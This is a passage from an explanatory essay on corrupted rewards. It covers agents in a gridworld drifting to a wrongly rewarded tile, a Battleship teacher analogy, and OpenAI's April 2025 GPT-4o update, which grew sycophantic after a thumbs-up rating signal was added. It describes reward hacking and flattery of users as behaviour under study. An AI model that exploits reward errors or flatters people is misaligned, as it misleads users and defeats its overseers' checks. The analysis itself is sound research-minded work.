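| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agents did better on average, but their results varied widely between runs because some still settled on it. Quantilising would help little if a teacher wrongly rewarded every shot beside a sunken ship, because late in a Battleship game the wrongly rewarded squares may outnumber the good ones.

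### Exploiting a mistake or causing one

In this model, the corruption function never changes, so the agent can go to a state where the reward is already wrong but cannot make a correct reward wrong. Everitt and colleagues leave the case where the agent can do so as an open question.

A teacher who gives +0.2 to every shot beside a ship, even a sunken one, makes a mistake that the agent can exploit by firing there. The teacher in our example with two openings would have used the strict standard if the agent had played well, so the agent's play caused the change of standard.

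The two problems need different checks. A second teacher who remembers which ships have sunk would expose the first mistake. But a second teacher who watched the same bad opening might become generous too, so the two teachers could agree and both be wrong. A better check for the second problem would be to have someone who has not seen the game score its shots in random order.

We could fit the second case into the model by treating the teacher's expectations as part of the state, so that a bad opening moves the agent into a state where the scores are too generous. But the paper's results assume that the agent always knows its state, and the agent cannot observe a teacher's expectations directly.

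### User ratings and GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, after users complained that it flattered them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the 25 April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the update's changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Sycophancy here means telling people what they want to hear.

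For example, suppose an honest answer gets 0.8 from the primary signal and 0.5 from users, while a flattering answer gets 0.5 and 0.9. If the user ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer scores higher when 0.4w is greater than 0.3(1 − w), or w is above about 0.43. Raising w past that point could therefore lead the model to start flattering people, even if neither signal changes.

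In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In the later one, it gave an early assessment that other changes, including those to memory and the use of fresher data, may also have contributed. OpenAI did not report how much of the flattery came from the ratings alone.

In this case, the model seems to have exploited an existing mistake in users' ratings rather than caused a new one. People already tended to approve of flattering answers, and the training made such answers more common. OpenAI's account contains no evidence that the model learned to change what users would approve of. The ratings had only two values, so the case doesn't show whether graded scores would have been safer.

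Before launch, OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, among other measures. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a report from DeepLearning.AI, says that some expert testers found the model slightly "off", but that good results from the user trial persuaded the company to release it. If users reward flattery, their ratings will favour a flattering model in a trial as well as in training, so the trial was a poor check for this mistake.
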